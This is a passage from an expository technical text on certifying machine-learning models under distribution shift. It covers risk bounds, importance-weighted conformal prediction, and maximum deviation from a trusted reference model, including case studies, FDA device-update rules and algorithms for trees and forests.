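The linear model has the lower worst-case error, 12% against 13%. But the neural network's error is never more than 1.5 times the lowest achievable error or 3 points above it, while the linear model's can be 3 times the lowest achievable error or 4 points above it. A relative limit cannot replace an absolute one, because if the lowest achievable error under some conditions were 40%, a model with 41% error would easily meet the relative limit. The lowest achievable error under new conditions is also usually unknown.

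### The total variation bound

The simplest bound on risk uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) uses an equivalent definition, the probability that two cases, one drawn from each distribution, differ when the draws are linked so that they match as often as possible.

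If losses lie between 0 and 1, it follows that

R_Q(*f*) ≤ R_P(*f*) + TV(*P*, *Q*).

If the case drawn from *P* and the case drawn from *Q* are the same, their losses are equal. If they differ, which happens with probability TV(*P*, *Q*), the loss can rise by at most 1. A model with 2% error on the training distribution therefore has at most 12% error at a total variation distance of 0.10. For wholly new inputs, the distance is 1 and the bound is 102%, which rules out no error rate.

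The bound is often very loose. Suppose 20% of patients at one hospital are over 70, while a second hospital has 30% over 70 and correspondingly fewer under 40. If nothing else differs, the distance between the two distributions is 0.10. Even if the model's 2% error at the first hospital comes entirely from patients over 70, it is wrong about only 10% of them, so its error at the second hospital is 3%. The bound is 12% because it does not account for patients over 70 being alike at both hospitals.

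Total variation can also be large when nothing important has changed. If the new camera's pictures are all slightly brighter than any in the training data, the distance is 1, although a person might not see the difference. Because the distance compares inputs together with their labels, measuring it also requires labels from the new setting, unless the shift is known to be a covariate shift.

### The domain adaptation bound

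In 2010 Ben-David and colleagues proved a bound that takes account of which models the developer could have chosen. It applies to classifiers with two classes. Let *H* be the model class, and write R_train and R_new for the error rates in the old and new settings. For every *f* in *H*,

R_new(*f*) ≤ R_train(*f*) + *D* + *J*.

The first term, R_train(*f*), is what an ordinary test estimates.

The term *D* measures how much the inputs have changed, as far as models in *H* can register the change:

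*D* = max over *g*, *g*′ in *H* of |P_new(*g*(X) ≠ *g*′(X)) − P_train(*g*(X) ≠ *g*′(X))|.

*D* measures the largest change in how often any two models in *H* disagree between the original setting and the new one, so it can be estimated from inputs without labels. *D* is never larger than the total variation distance and can be much smaller. If every model in *H* uses only temperature and pulse, and the new patients differ only in height, *D* is zero. But if *H* contains flexible networks, some pair will agree on all adults and disagree on all infants. If the new patients are all infants, *D* is 1, and the bound is as useless as the previous one.

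The last term is the lowest combined error that a single model can achieve in both settings:

*J* = min over *g* in *H* of [R_train(*g*) + R_new(*g*)].

The proof compares *f* with the model *g*\* that achieves this minimum:

1. In the new setting, *f* can be wrong only where *g*\* is wrong or the two disagree, so R_new(*f*) ≤ R_new(*g*\*) + P_new(*f* ≠ *g*\*).
2. By the definition of *D*, they disagree at most *D* more often in the new setting than in the old one.
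3. In the old setting, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, which happens at most R_train(*f*) + R_train(*g*\*) of the time.

Adding these up gives the bound.

Estimating *J* requires labels from the new setting, because *J* contains R_new. Suppose two hospitals have the same input distribution, so *D* is zero, and *f* has 2% error at the first. If the second hospital treats patients the same way, *f* has 2% error there too. But if a new treatment there reverses the outcome for 15% of patients, any model that is right about one of these patients at one hospital is wrong at the other, so *J* is at least 0.15. The error of *f* at the second hospital is then between 13% and 17%. The unlabelled data look the same in both cases. A developer who drops *J* from the bound assumes that one model can do well in both settings.

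### Importance weighting

Under covariate shift, the relation between inputs and labels stays the same, and developers can do better than a bound. They can estimate the new risk from old cases by giving each one the weight

*w*(*x*) = *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*),

where *p* and *q* are now the densities of the inputs. The method relies on the identity

E_Q[*L*(*f*(X), Y)] = E_P[*w*(X)·*L*(*f*(X), Y)].

Suppose 20% of training patients and 60% of new patients are old. Old patients get a weight of 3 and young ones 0.5. If the model is wrong about 10% of the old and 2% of the young, its error on the training distribution is 3.6%, and the weighted estimate of its error on the new distribution is 0.2 × 3 × 10% + 0.8 × 0.5 × 2% = 6.8%.

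Outside the support, there are no training cases to give more weight to, and the weight itself is undefined because *p*(*x*) is zero. If 5% of the new patients are infants and the training data contain none, the weighted average leaves infants out, and their errors could add anywhere from 0 to 5 percentage points to the overall error rate.

The weighted average can be unreliable even within the support, because a few heavily weighted cases can dominate it. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*². If one of 1,000 cases has a weight of 500 and the others each have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is about 9.

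The weights can be very large even when the shift is small. Wang and Goel (2026) give an example in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*. In its one-dimensional form, training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the new setting, 99% of inputs have the same distribution, but the other 1% fall between 0 and 0.0001. The total variation distance is only 0.01, yet the weight in the tiny region is about 101, and it grows without limit as the region shrinks. Wang and Goel add that when weights are learnt from data, the usual methods overestimate them in regions with few or no training examples.

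### What conformal prediction promises

Importance weighting also repairs a popular method for attaching error bars to predictions. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, turns any model's prediction into an interval, or, for a classifier, into a set of labels. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Train the model *f* on some of the data.
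2. Compute its errors |*y*ᵢ − *f*(*x*ᵢ)| on *n* other labelled cases, called the calibration set.
3. To get 90% coverage, find the error *e* that ranks 0.9·(*n* + 1) from the bottom, rounding up.
4. For a new input *x*, report the interval *f*(*x*) ± *e*.

Suppose a model predicts how many days patients will stay in hospital, and there are 99 calibration cases. If the 90th smallest error is 3 days, a prediction of 7 days becomes an interval from 4 to 10. When the new case comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, however bad the model is, although a bad model gets wide intervals.

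The method guarantees that P(Y is in the interval) ≥ 1 − α. If we count a loss of 1 whenever the interval misses, the risk is at most α, but only under the training distribution. The guarantee is also an average over patients, so coverage of 95% for nine-tenths of them and 45% for the rest satisfies a 90% guarantee. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) cites a proof that, when inputs vary continuously, any method that guarantees the promised coverage at almost every individual input, whatever the distribution, must give intervals of infinite expected length.

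The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets. Pournaderi notes that for about half of these sets, the actual coverage is below the target even without any shift. A larger safety margin makes such a shortfall unlikely. With 1,000 calibration cases, aiming for about 94% coverage gives 95% confidence that the actual coverage is at least 90%.

### Weighted intervals and infinite ones

Under covariate shift, Tibshirani and colleagues weight each calibration error by *w*(*x*ᵢ). They also give weight to the new case, whose error they treat as infinite because it is unknown. The share of each calibration error and the share at infinity are

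*w*(*x*ᵢ)/(Σ*w*(*x*ⱼ) + *w*(*x*)) and *w*(*x*)/(Σ*w*(*x*ⱼ) + *w*(*x*)).

The new *e* is the smallest value with at least 1 − α of the total weight at or below it. If the weights are right, this restores the guarantee.

The interval becomes infinite when the share at infinity exceeds α, because the calibration errors together then carry less than 1 − α of the weight. With 99 calibration cases of weight 1 and a target of 90%, this happens when the new case has a weight above 11. An infinite interval is correct but useless to the doctor, because it means the calibration data support no limit on the error for this patient.

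Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, using 5,000 random splits of the data. With a target of 90%, ordinary intervals covered 90.2% of unshifted test cases but only 82.2% after a covariate shift. Weighting with the true ratios raised coverage to 90.8%, and estimated ratios gave 91.0%. This was an easy test, because there were only five input variables and the researchers had created the shift themselves. Even so, one of their two methods for estimating the weights sometimes returned an infinite weight, which they prevented by limiting the estimates.

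Wang and Goel cap the weights at a chosen value *B* while learning them, then raise the target coverage to compensate for what the cap leaves out. In their example, a cap of 10 leaves out about 0.9% of the new distribution, so the target would rise from 90% to roughly 91%. Pournaderi shows that earlier bounds, which are based on the largest weight, exaggerate the difficulty when the subgroup grows from 0.05% to 1%. With 2,100 calibration cases, those bounds give an effective sample size of only 100, while Pournaderi's gives about 400 because few of the new cases have a large weight.

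When the old and new inputs barely overlap, *KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) restricts the guarantee to new cases in the region that both distributions cover. In predicting molecular properties, it reduced the gap between target and actual coverage by over 50% compared with existing methods.

### Coverage under broader shifts

Real shifts are rarely pure covariate shifts, and uncorrected intervals can then fail badly. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) tested conformal prediction on ImageNet-C, a set of artificially distorted photographs. With a target of 90%, average coverage fell to about 80% under the mildest distortions and to about 30% under the most severe. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife pictures from automatic cameras, natural changes lowered coverage by roughly 10%. But in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*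 (2026), coverage changed by less than one percentage point on online comments about different demographic groups and on Amazon reviews.

Aolaritei and colleagues guarantee coverage over a stated set of distributions. Their set allows every case to change slightly, so that its error score moves by up to ε, and a fraction ρ of cases to change in any way at all. If *F*(*e*) is the coverage of a cut-off *e* on the training distribution, the worst coverage over the set is

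*F*(*e* − ε) − ρ.

When ε is zero, this is the total variation bound, so 90% coverage can fall to 88% at a distance of 0.02. A higher cut-off can correct this, but if ρ reaches α, no finite cut-off is enough. On iWildCam, suitable values of ε and ρ restored 90% coverage with sets of about 7 of the 182 classes. However, these values were found by measuring coverage on labelled pictures from the new locations, which a developer would not normally have.

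Xu, Xie and Chen (2025), in *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, bound the loss of coverage by a Wasserstein distance and train the model to reduce that distance. On six datasets, their method reduced coverage gaps to 3.2%, with sets 37% smaller on average than those of a worst-case approach. The smaller sets come with some loss of coverage, since a gap of 3.2 points below a 90% target means coverage of about 87%.

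### Objections and replies

One objection to this definition is that someone has to choose the set of distributions. The review *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) notes this difficulty and adds that the method treats all distributions inside the set equally and ignores those outside it. A model can therefore meet the error bound for a set of radius 0.10 and far exceed it for a set of radius 0.11.

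Defenders of this definition can answer that every safety claim assumes something about future cases, and that stating the set at least lets others challenge the assumption. A developer can also use past data to choose the set. With data from 20 other hospitals, she can measure how far each differs from her training distribution and choose a radius that covers them all. If the next hospital is a random draw from the same population of hospitals, the chance that it differs more than any of the 20 is 1 in 21. This method does not protect against a change that affects every hospital at once, such as a new disease.

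A large set also leads to too much caution. A total variation ball of radius 0.10 includes distributions that give 10% of their probability to cases the model gets wrong, so the worst-case error is at least 10% for every model. A hospital with a 5% limit would have to reject them all, even one that makes no errors on the training distribution. Conformal methods show the same tendency. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) presents a method that reduces the loss of coverage on shifted images but produces larger sets of labels.

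The best reply is to use knowledge of the application to choose a narrower set. In the example with patients over 70, if we know that only the age mix can change, the limit falls from 12% to 10% for every possible mix, and to 3% for the actual one. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) does this by guaranteeing coverage for all shifts whose density ratio belongs to a class stated in advance. If the knowledge used to choose the set is wrong and the actual shift falls outside it, the guarantee may not hold.

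The most serious safety objection is that an average can hide a single disastrous output. Suppose a model recommends a fatal dose for 1 patient in 100,000. This adds 0.001 percentage points to its error rate. Even the worst distribution in a chi-squared ball of radius 0.2 raises the share of such patients only to about 0.14%, so the model could easily meet a 5% limit.

One answer is to bound the expected harm instead of the error rate. If a death counts 1,000 times as much as an ordinary error, the fatal doses contribute 0.01 to the expected harm under the training distribution and about 1.4 in the worst case. The model then fails any reasonable limit, provided someone knows about the fatal doses. Finding even one by testing on randomly chosen patients would probably take tens of thousands of cases.

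Another answer is to enlarge the set of distributions. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) notes that a large enough Wasserstein ball contains every distribution that puts all its probability on a single case. The error limit then applies to each possible case separately, so low error on other cases cannot offset a large error on one. But if the set pairs each input with every possible label, no useful model can meet the limit, and if it includes only the correct labels, someone has to know the correct label for every input.

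## Safety as bounded deviation from a reference model

Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, avoid the need for correct labels by comparing the new model *f* with a reference model *f*₀, which people already trust. They look for the input on which the two differ most:

max over *x* in *C* of *D*(*f*(*x*), *f*₀(*x*)).

Here *D* measures the difference between two outputs, and *C*, the certification set, contains every input the model might conceivably receive. The result is the maximum deviation. Suppose a new neural network's estimates of sepsis risk are within 3 percentage points of a hospital's old risk score for almost every patient. But for a patient with a body temperature of 27 °C, the old score gives a risk of 60% and the network gives 5%. If no other input gives a larger difference, the maximum deviation is 0.55, however rare such patients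 are.

We can define *f* as safe, relative to *f*₀ and over *C*, if the maximum deviation is at most some limit *d*. A model that recommends a fatal dose for 1 patient in 100,000 would fail, as long as *C* includes that patient and the reference model gives her a sensible dose. Wei and colleagues, who include Varshney, set no such limit, but use the maximum deviation to help assess safety.

### Measuring the difference

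*D* should be zero when the two outputs are equal and should never decrease as they move further apart. For a classifier, Wei and colleagues compare scores instead of predicted classes, because two classes can only be the same or different. In their case studies, *D* is the absolute difference between the two predicted probabilities.

The choice of scale can change which deviation counts as larger. If the reference model predicts a 50% risk for a patient and the new model predicts 60%, the probabilities differ by 0.10 and the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by 0.41. If the reference model predicts 2% and the new model 0.1%, the probabilities differ by only 0.019 but the log-odds by 3.0. A doctor who sends home everyone with a risk below 1% would care more about the second difference, because only that one changes the decision.

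Wei and colleagues suggest that *D* be symmetric so that it favours neither model. A hospital might still prefer an asymmetric *D* that penalises the new model more when its estimate of sepsis risk is below the old score's than when it is above.

If the new model abstains, *D* takes a fixed value between zero and its maximum. If this value is 0.3, abstaining counts as worse than a deviation of 0.2 and better than one of 0.5.

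### Where a reference model comes from

The simplest reference model is a constant, such as the average prediction. The maximum deviation then measures only how extreme the new model's outputs can get, so a reference that varies with the input is usually more informative.

Some fields already have trusted models. American lenders use the FICO credit score, and doctors use CHADS₂, which adds up a few points to estimate a patient's risk of stroke. Thousands of people have worked with such scores for decades and know how they behave.

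In other fields, experts can check an interpretable model fitted to data. Wei and colleagues give the example of semiconductor factories, where engineers like decision trees because they can explain the trees to their superiors when something goes wrong. The engineers let a tree make automated predictions only if the pressures, gas flows and temperatures it uses make sense for the process.

People can also come to trust a model through long use or a regulator's approval, even if nobody fully understands it. An online shop that has run the same recommendation model for some time could use it as the reference for the next version.

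For some tasks, no simple model covers every situation. General rules for driving a car are hard to write, but "stop or turn when there is an obstacle ahead" is a simple rule for one situation. Wei and colleagues suggest using such local rules to spot-check a model in selected difficult scenarios.

### The certification set

*C* should include improbable inputs and leave out only physically or logically impossible ones. A body temperature of 27 °C belongs in it, because severe hypothermia happens. *C* can also extend beyond the training data. For example, developers who trained a model on men can include women to see how it might behave on them.

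For a table with a few columns, *C* can be every possible input. For pictures, that would consist almost entirely of meaningless noise. Wei and colleagues therefore also define a set that stays near real examples. They take a dataset *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, which needs no labels, and draw a ball of radius *r* around each point:

*C* = all *x* with ‖*x* − *x*ᵢ‖ ≤ *r* for at least one *i*.

In their case studies, the distance is the largest change in any one feature, and they measure numerical features in standard deviations. If patients' ages have a standard deviation of 15 years, a radius of 0.2 lets each patient's age change by up to three years, and every other numerical feature by up to 0.2 of its standard deviation. Categorical features such as marital status can change only if the radius is at least 1, and they can then take any value.

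With a radius of zero, *C* is just the dataset, which can be far too small. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) constructs two logistic models that give identical predictions for every test case, because they differ only in how they use an input that stays dormant in the test data. Both are 82.4% accurate on the test set, but when the dormant input becomes active after deployment, one keeps that accuracy and the other falls to 40.9%. Their maximum deviation over the test set is zero, but a certification set in which the dormant input can vary would reveal the difference.

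### What a small deviation proves

Write *t*(*x*) for the correct value at *x*, such as the true risk for patients with those readings. If the reference model errs by at most *e* everywhere in *C*, and the new model deviates from it by at most *d*, then for every *x* in *C*

|*f*(*x*) − *t*(*x*)| ≤ |*f*(*x*) − *f*₀(*x*)| + |*f*₀(*x*) − *t*(*x*)| ≤ *d* + *e*.

If the old score is never wrong by more than 0.10 and the new model stays within 0.05 of it, the new model is never wrong by more than 0.15. This holds for each patient separately.

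The argument requires *D* to satisfy the triangle inequality, which rules out the squared difference but not the absolute difference. For example, if the new model outputs 0, the reference outputs 1 and the truth is 2, the squared deviation and the reference's squared error are both 1, but the new model's squared error is 4.

Without a bound on the reference model's error *e*, a small deviation from that model does not limit the new model's error. Suppose a risk score developed for adults gives an infant a 5% risk when the true risk is 45%. A new model within 2 percentage points of this score is then at least 38 points too low. In general, wherever the reference model errs by *e*, a model within *d* of it errs by at least *e* − *d*.

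A large deviation between two models means that at least one of them has a large error. If their predictions differ by 0.8 on the same input, at least one must be wrong by 0.4 or more, though we cannot tell which from the deviation alone.

A bound on *e* is difficult to establish because it has to cover all of *C*, including inputs for which nobody has labels. Doctors learn from decades of use how well a score works for the patients they have seen, but very little about how it works for a patient with a body temperature of 27 °C. If the score is simple, experts can at least check its prediction for such a patient.

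A hospital may need outputs that are acceptable rather than exact. If any dose from 40 to 70 mg is acceptable for certain patients and the reference model always recommends 50 to 60 mg, a new model that deviates from it by at most 10 mg also gives acceptable doses. But someone still has to establish that the reference model's outputs are acceptable on every input in *C*, which amounts to bounding its error.

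A small deviation can also change a decision. If doctors treat patients whose predicted risk is above 50%, a change from 49% to 51% means the patient is treated. The decision is certain to stay the same only when the reference model's output is more than *d* from the threshold. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) uses a similar condition to compare compressed language models with the originals. Compression doesn't change the original's decision to accept or reject if the gap between its two logits is larger than the change in that gap. Using this condition requires an upper limit on that change, and the paper finds that a generic worst-case limit would be far too loose to be useful.

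### An odd dip in the income data

Wei and colleagues tried their method on Adult Income, a public dataset for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Their reference model was a decision tree with eight leaves, which was right on about 85.0% of test cases. The new model was an explainable boosting machine, which was right on about 86.2%. This additive model has a separate curve for each feature, adds up the values of the curves, and converts the sum into a probability.

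The largest deviations mostly came from married, well-educated people with high capital gains. The tree gives everyone in this group a 99.6% probability of a high income. Wei and colleagues searched the group for the inputs to which the additive model gives the lowest probability. These inputs had capital losses of at most $78 at radii up to 0.6, and between $1,598 and $1,759 at radii of 0.8 or more.

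The additive model's curve for capital losses is strangely low in that interval. People who report capital losses usually do so to offset capital gains and tend to have high incomes, so the dip makes little sense. Wei and colleagues call it a possible artefact that deserves investigation. Their search found the dip automatically. They would not have found it from the test cases alone, because the one with the lowest prediction in this group had no capital loss.

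### Two disagreements about mortgages

The second case study uses American mortgage applications from 2018, of which lenders approved nearly 93%. Wei and colleagues imagine a lender whose experts consider an eight-leaf decision tree safe but want a more accurate model. The tree's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on approved and on denied applications, was 70.9%. Explainable boosting machines reached about 72%.

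They first looked for applicants to whom the additive model gives a much higher probability of approval than the tree. All of them had a debt-to-income ratio above 52%, for which the tree predicts a low probability, and all had requested a preapproval, which greatly raises the additive model's prediction. Such applicants also appear in the test data, where the most extreme one had a ratio of 55%. An expert might prefer the tree's prediction here, reasoning that a request for preapproval does not make a heavily indebted applicant less risky.

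They then looked for applicants to whom the additive model gives a much lower probability of approval than the tree does. These all fell in one leaf, where the tree gives everyone a 65.2% chance. The table shows the most extreme applicant in the test data and the most extreme one within a radius of 0.4.

| | In the test data | Within a radius of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Debt-to-income ratio | 46% | 52% |
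| Loan as a share of property value | 95% | 100% to 101% |
| Property value | $415,000 | $120,000 |
| Income | $77,000 | at most $28,500 |

Every change makes the applicant a worse prospect. The additive model lowers its prediction, while the tree still gives 65.2%. In this case, an expert might prefer the new model and conclude that the reference model is too crude.

The experts in both cases are hypothetical, so the study shows that the search finds disagreements worth discussing, but it did not test how well real experts would settle them. When neither model is clearly right, Wei and colleagues suggest being cautious about using either, and possibly abstaining.

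These examples show why Wei and colleagues think it would be "overly simplistic" to choose models by minimising the maximum deviation. An exact copy of the tree would have a deviation of zero and improve nothing. They regard a large deviation as a possible reason to investigate, so the input that produces it matters as much as its size. The size can still help to choose between models of similar accuracy. On the income data, some changes to the models raised the maximum deviation without improving accuracy, which they take as a sign of added risk for no benefit.

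### Changes to approved medical devices

Many medical devices reach the US market through a 510(k), a notification in which the manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, known as the predicate. Wei and colleagues propose using the approved version as *f*₀ when a manufacturer updates the model in a device. A small maximum deviation from it would then be evidence of equivalence.

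The FDA judges a software change more by its consequences than by its size. According to its *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), a change requires a new 510(k) if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, "either positively or negatively". An update meant to significantly improve patients' outcomes will therefore probably need one.

A major change in intended use also requires a new submission, even if the software stays the same. Suppose the FDA has approved a model only for adults, and the manufacturer wants to sell it for use in children. The model's deviation from the approved version is zero, but the approved version may predict poorly for children. The new use changes *C*, and therefore the bound on *e*.

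Since December 2022, manufacturers have also been able to get changes approved in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4*, changes consistent with an approved plan need no new submission. A device with 510(k) clearance must remain substantially equivalent to its predicate after the change. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that plans for AI-enabled devices describe the changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that some changes still require a new submission.

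The statute also limits how far the reference can drift. Only the version that the FDA cleared or approved before the planned changes may serve as a predicate, so a manufacturer cannot use one planned update as the predicate for the next. Without this rule, ten updates that each deviated by 0.05 from the one before could end up 0.5 from the original. Drift remains possible across separate clearances, because a newly cleared device can become the predicate for another.

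The statute sets no numerical limit on how much a model's outputs may change. A small maximum deviation could support a claim of substantial equivalence, but the FDA would still have to judge safety and effectiveness.

For generative AI devices that accept open-ended inputs, even listing everything in *C* may be impractical. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA considers it impractical to test every conceivable input and is exploring assessments modelled on how doctors train and qualify. The discussion paper, from August 2026, is not official guidance.

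### Bad references, impossible inputs and rare ones

Few researchers seem to have taken up or criticised the proposal directly, but Wei and colleagues discuss several of its weaknesses themselves.

The result depends on the choice of reference model. Two skin-cancer networks that both rely on doctors' ink marks could agree closely on every picture and make the same mistakes. A dishonest developer could hide the new model's faults by choosing a reference model that shares them. Wei and colleagues recommend transparent documentation and say that using more than one reference model may help. If two reference models differ by more than 2*d* on some input, no model can be within *d* of both, so comparing a model with both will expose the conflict.

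Another weakness is that *C* may contain impossible inputs. Balls and boxes make the maximum easier to compute, but they ignore relations between features. On the income data, some of the extreme inputs described female husbands, though this combination contributed little to the deviation. On data from Lending Club, an online lender, one search with no limit on the radius produced a borrower with an annual income of $100 and a debt-to-income ratio of 999%. Formulas link income, debt ratio, interest rate and instalments, but Wei and colleagues could not say whether this borrower violated them.

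Impossible inputs can only raise the maximum deviation, so a small value is still valid when *C* is too large, but a large value may be a false alarm. Developers could add constraints to remove impossible combinations, but removing those that are merely improbable would defeat the purpose, because it would also exclude the patient at 27 °C.

The maximum deviation also ignores how often a disagreement occurs. A model that deviates by 0.4 for one patient in ten gets the same result as one that deviates by 0.4 for one in ten million, though the first could do far more harm. Wei and colleagues chose this deliberately, because harmful outputs often come from inputs that nobody anticipated in the data, and any estimate of how likely those inputs are would rely on the same data.

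Maximum deviation is a conservative measure of safety. On the income data, some logistic regression models had maximum deviations above 0.94 with a radius of only 0.1, when the largest possible value is 1. When several models are that close to the limit, the maximum is of little use for comparing them. A developer can get more detail by computing it for each age group or for each leaf of the reference tree. Wei and colleagues also suggest versions that partly account for likelihood, which would be less conservative but might give a weaker guarantee.

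## Computing the maximum deviation

Comparing two models on a list of inputs gives only a lower bound on their maximum deviation, because they may differ more on an untested input. If any feature is continuous, the certification set *C* normally contains infinitely many inputs, so testing them all is impossible. Wei and colleagues therefore use the form of the models. For some model classes this gives the exact maximum with little computation, and for others it gives only upper and lower bounds.

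### Two trees

A decision tree has a constant output in each leaf. The difference between two trees' outputs is therefore constant within each region where a leaf of one overlaps a leaf of the other, and the maximum deviation is the largest of these differences.

Suppose a new tree *f* and a reference tree *f*₀ use a single feature that runs from 0 to 10. The new tree gives 0.2 below 3, 0.6 from 3 to 7 and 0.9 above 7. The reference gives 0.3 below 5 and 0.5 above.

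| Feature | *f* | *f*₀ | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 3 to 5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 5 to 7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Above 7 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The maximum deviation is 0.4. If *C* runs only from 0 to 6, the last row drops out and the maximum is 0.3.

With more features, each leaf is a box defined by a range of values for each feature. Two leaves overlap when their ranges overlap for every feature. A tree with 50 leaves and a reference with 8 have at most 400 overlapping pairs, however many features they use. The same method works for a list of if-then rules that each test one feature, because such a list is a lopsided tree.

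The maximum deviation may be undesirably large even when it can be computed exactly. On the Adult Income data, trees with nine or ten leaves deviated from the eight-leaf reference by at most 0.114. On the mortgage data, the deviation was also small for a ten-leaf tree but rose quickly as trees grew larger.

### Linear and additive models

An additive model adds up one curve per feature, and a linear model is the special case where every curve is a straight line. If *C* is a box, each feature can take its most extreme value regardless of the others' values, so one can search the features separately. With 20 features and 10 steps in each curve, this means checking 200 values instead of 10²⁰ combinations.

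Take *f* = 2*a* − *b* and *f*₀ = *a*, with *a* between 0 and 3 and *b* between 0 and 2. The difference, *a* − *b*, is largest at *a* = 3 and *b* = 0, where it is 3, and smallest at *a* = 0 and *b* = 2, where it is −2. The maximum deviation is therefore 3. If *a* may reach 10, the maximum deviation grows to 10, because the two models have different slopes in *a* and their difference increases with *a*.

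The curves of an additive model can level off instead. On the Lending Club data, explainable boosting machines had much lower maximum deviations than logistic regression, and Wei and colleagues think this is probably because their curves stay bounded.

When the reference is a tree, the maximum deviation can be computed one leaf at a time. Suppose the reference predicts a 30% risk throughout a leaf, and the new model adds up each feature's contribution to the log-odds. If age contributes between −1 and 1 in that leaf, and pulse between −0.5 and 2, the total log-odds range from −1.5 to 3, or risks of 18% to 95%. The largest deviation in the leaf is 0.65, at the upper end. Checking the two ends is enough because the deviation never shrinks as the prediction moves further from the reference. A reference with eight leaves therefore needs 16 searches, one for the minimum and one for the maximum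 in each leaf.

Some cases fall outside this method:

- If both models are additive, the outputs must be on the scale on which the curves add up. For two logistic regressions that means log-odds, so the method does not give the largest difference in probability.
- If the effect of age depends on pulse, one cannot search the two separately. Wei and colleagues switched off such interactions in their models.
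- If *C* is not a box, one can enclose it in the smallest box that contains it, but the result is then only an upper limit. Linear models are more flexible, since any convex set will do. The rule that LDL cholesterol cannot exceed total cholesterol leaves a convex set, so a linear model can respect it.

The maximum deviation can still be computed over a union of balls around real examples, because each ball is a box when distance means the largest change in any one feature. The search covers each overlap between a ball and a leaf of the reference. On the income and mortgage data, the maximum deviations of linear and additive models were higher with balls of positive radius than on the test cases alone. They rose sharply at a radius of 1, where categorical features can change.

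### Tree ensembles

A random forest averages the predictions of many trees. In principle one can still list every region where all the trees are constant, but there may be too many to list in practice. A forest of 100 trees with 10 leaves each has 10¹⁰⁰ ways to pick one leaf per tree.

Wei and colleagues turn the problem into a search on a graph, using methods that other researchers had developed to test the robustness of forests. Each leaf of each tree, including the reference tree, is a point in the graph, and a line joins two points if their leaves overlap. A clique is a set of points that are all joined to one another. Boxes that overlap in pairs also share a common region, so a clique with one leaf from every tree marks a region where every model output is constant. The search has four steps:

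1. Build a clique one tree at a time, adding only leaves that overlap all those already in it.
2. At each stage, compute an upper limit for every clique that could follow. For each remaining tree, take the compatible leaf that would increase the deviation most, without checking whether these leaves overlap each other.
3. If this upper limit is no higher than the largest deviation found so far, abandon the branch.
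4. When the clique has a leaf from every tree, compute its deviation. The largest deviation found so far is a lower limit on the maximum.

Suppose a forest averages two trees and the reference is always 0.3. Tree A gives 0.2 for inputs below 4 and 0.8 above, and tree B gives 0.9 for inputs below 3 and 0.1 above. The highest leaves of the two trees average 0.85, so the initial upper limit on the deviation is 0.55, even though those leaves do not overlap.

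The search now takes A's leaf for inputs below 4. The highest average still possible is 0.55, a deviation of 0.25, and inputs below 3 reach it. A's other leaf is compatible only with B's leaf of 0.1, which gives an average of 0.45 and a deviation of 0.15. The search skips that branch because 0.15 is less than 0.25, so the maximum deviation is exactly 0.25.

One can stop this search at any time, and the true maximum will lie between the current limits. Wei and colleagues stopped after two hours. On the Adult Income data, the upper limit fell as they added trees to the forest, possibly because averaging over more trees makes the predictions smoother. On Lending Club, it stayed at about 0.7.

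A falling upper limit is encouraging for large forests, but it does not prove that the true maximum falls. Proving this would require a lower limit for a small forest that exceeds the upper limit for a large one, and complete cliques became harder to find as forests grew. An upper limit of 0.7 is also weak when the largest possible deviation is 1. In practice, the exact maximum can be computed only for forests small enough for the search to finish.

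### Models that one can only query

An auditor may be able to send inputs to a model and see its outputs without seeing how it works, for example if it runs on a supplier's servers. She can still search for large deviations by choosing each input based on earlier outputs. One algorithm for this, hierarchical optimistic optimization, divides *C* into smaller and smaller cells and tests more inputs from cells where the deviation might still be high.

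The regret after *q* queries is the true maximum minus the deviation at the input that the algorithm returns. If the true maximum is 0.40 and the algorithm finds 0.33, the regret is 0.07. For two black boxes, Wei and colleagues cite a bound on the regret of a constant times

(ln *q* / *q*)^(1/(*v* + 2)).

The near-optimality dimension *v* describes how hard it is to narrow down the search. It is high if many separate small regions have deviations close to the maximum.

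They then define an interpretable model as one for which we can easily divide *C* into a few pieces and the output changes smoothly within each piece:

|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*)| ≤ *c*·(distance between *x* and *y*)^β.

For a tree, the pieces are the leaves and *c* is zero. A linear model has a single piece, with β = 1. If both models are interpretable, their pieces together cut *C* into some number *k* of smaller ones, and with *d* features the regret is at most a constant times

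(*k*/*q*)^(β/(*d* + 2β)).

With β = 1 and four features, the exponent is 1/6, so halving this bound takes 64 times as many queries. For black boxes with *v* = 10, the exponent is 1/12, so halving the bound takes over 4,000 times as many. The black-box bound still applies if only one of the models is interpretable.

### Does this show that interpretability aids safety?

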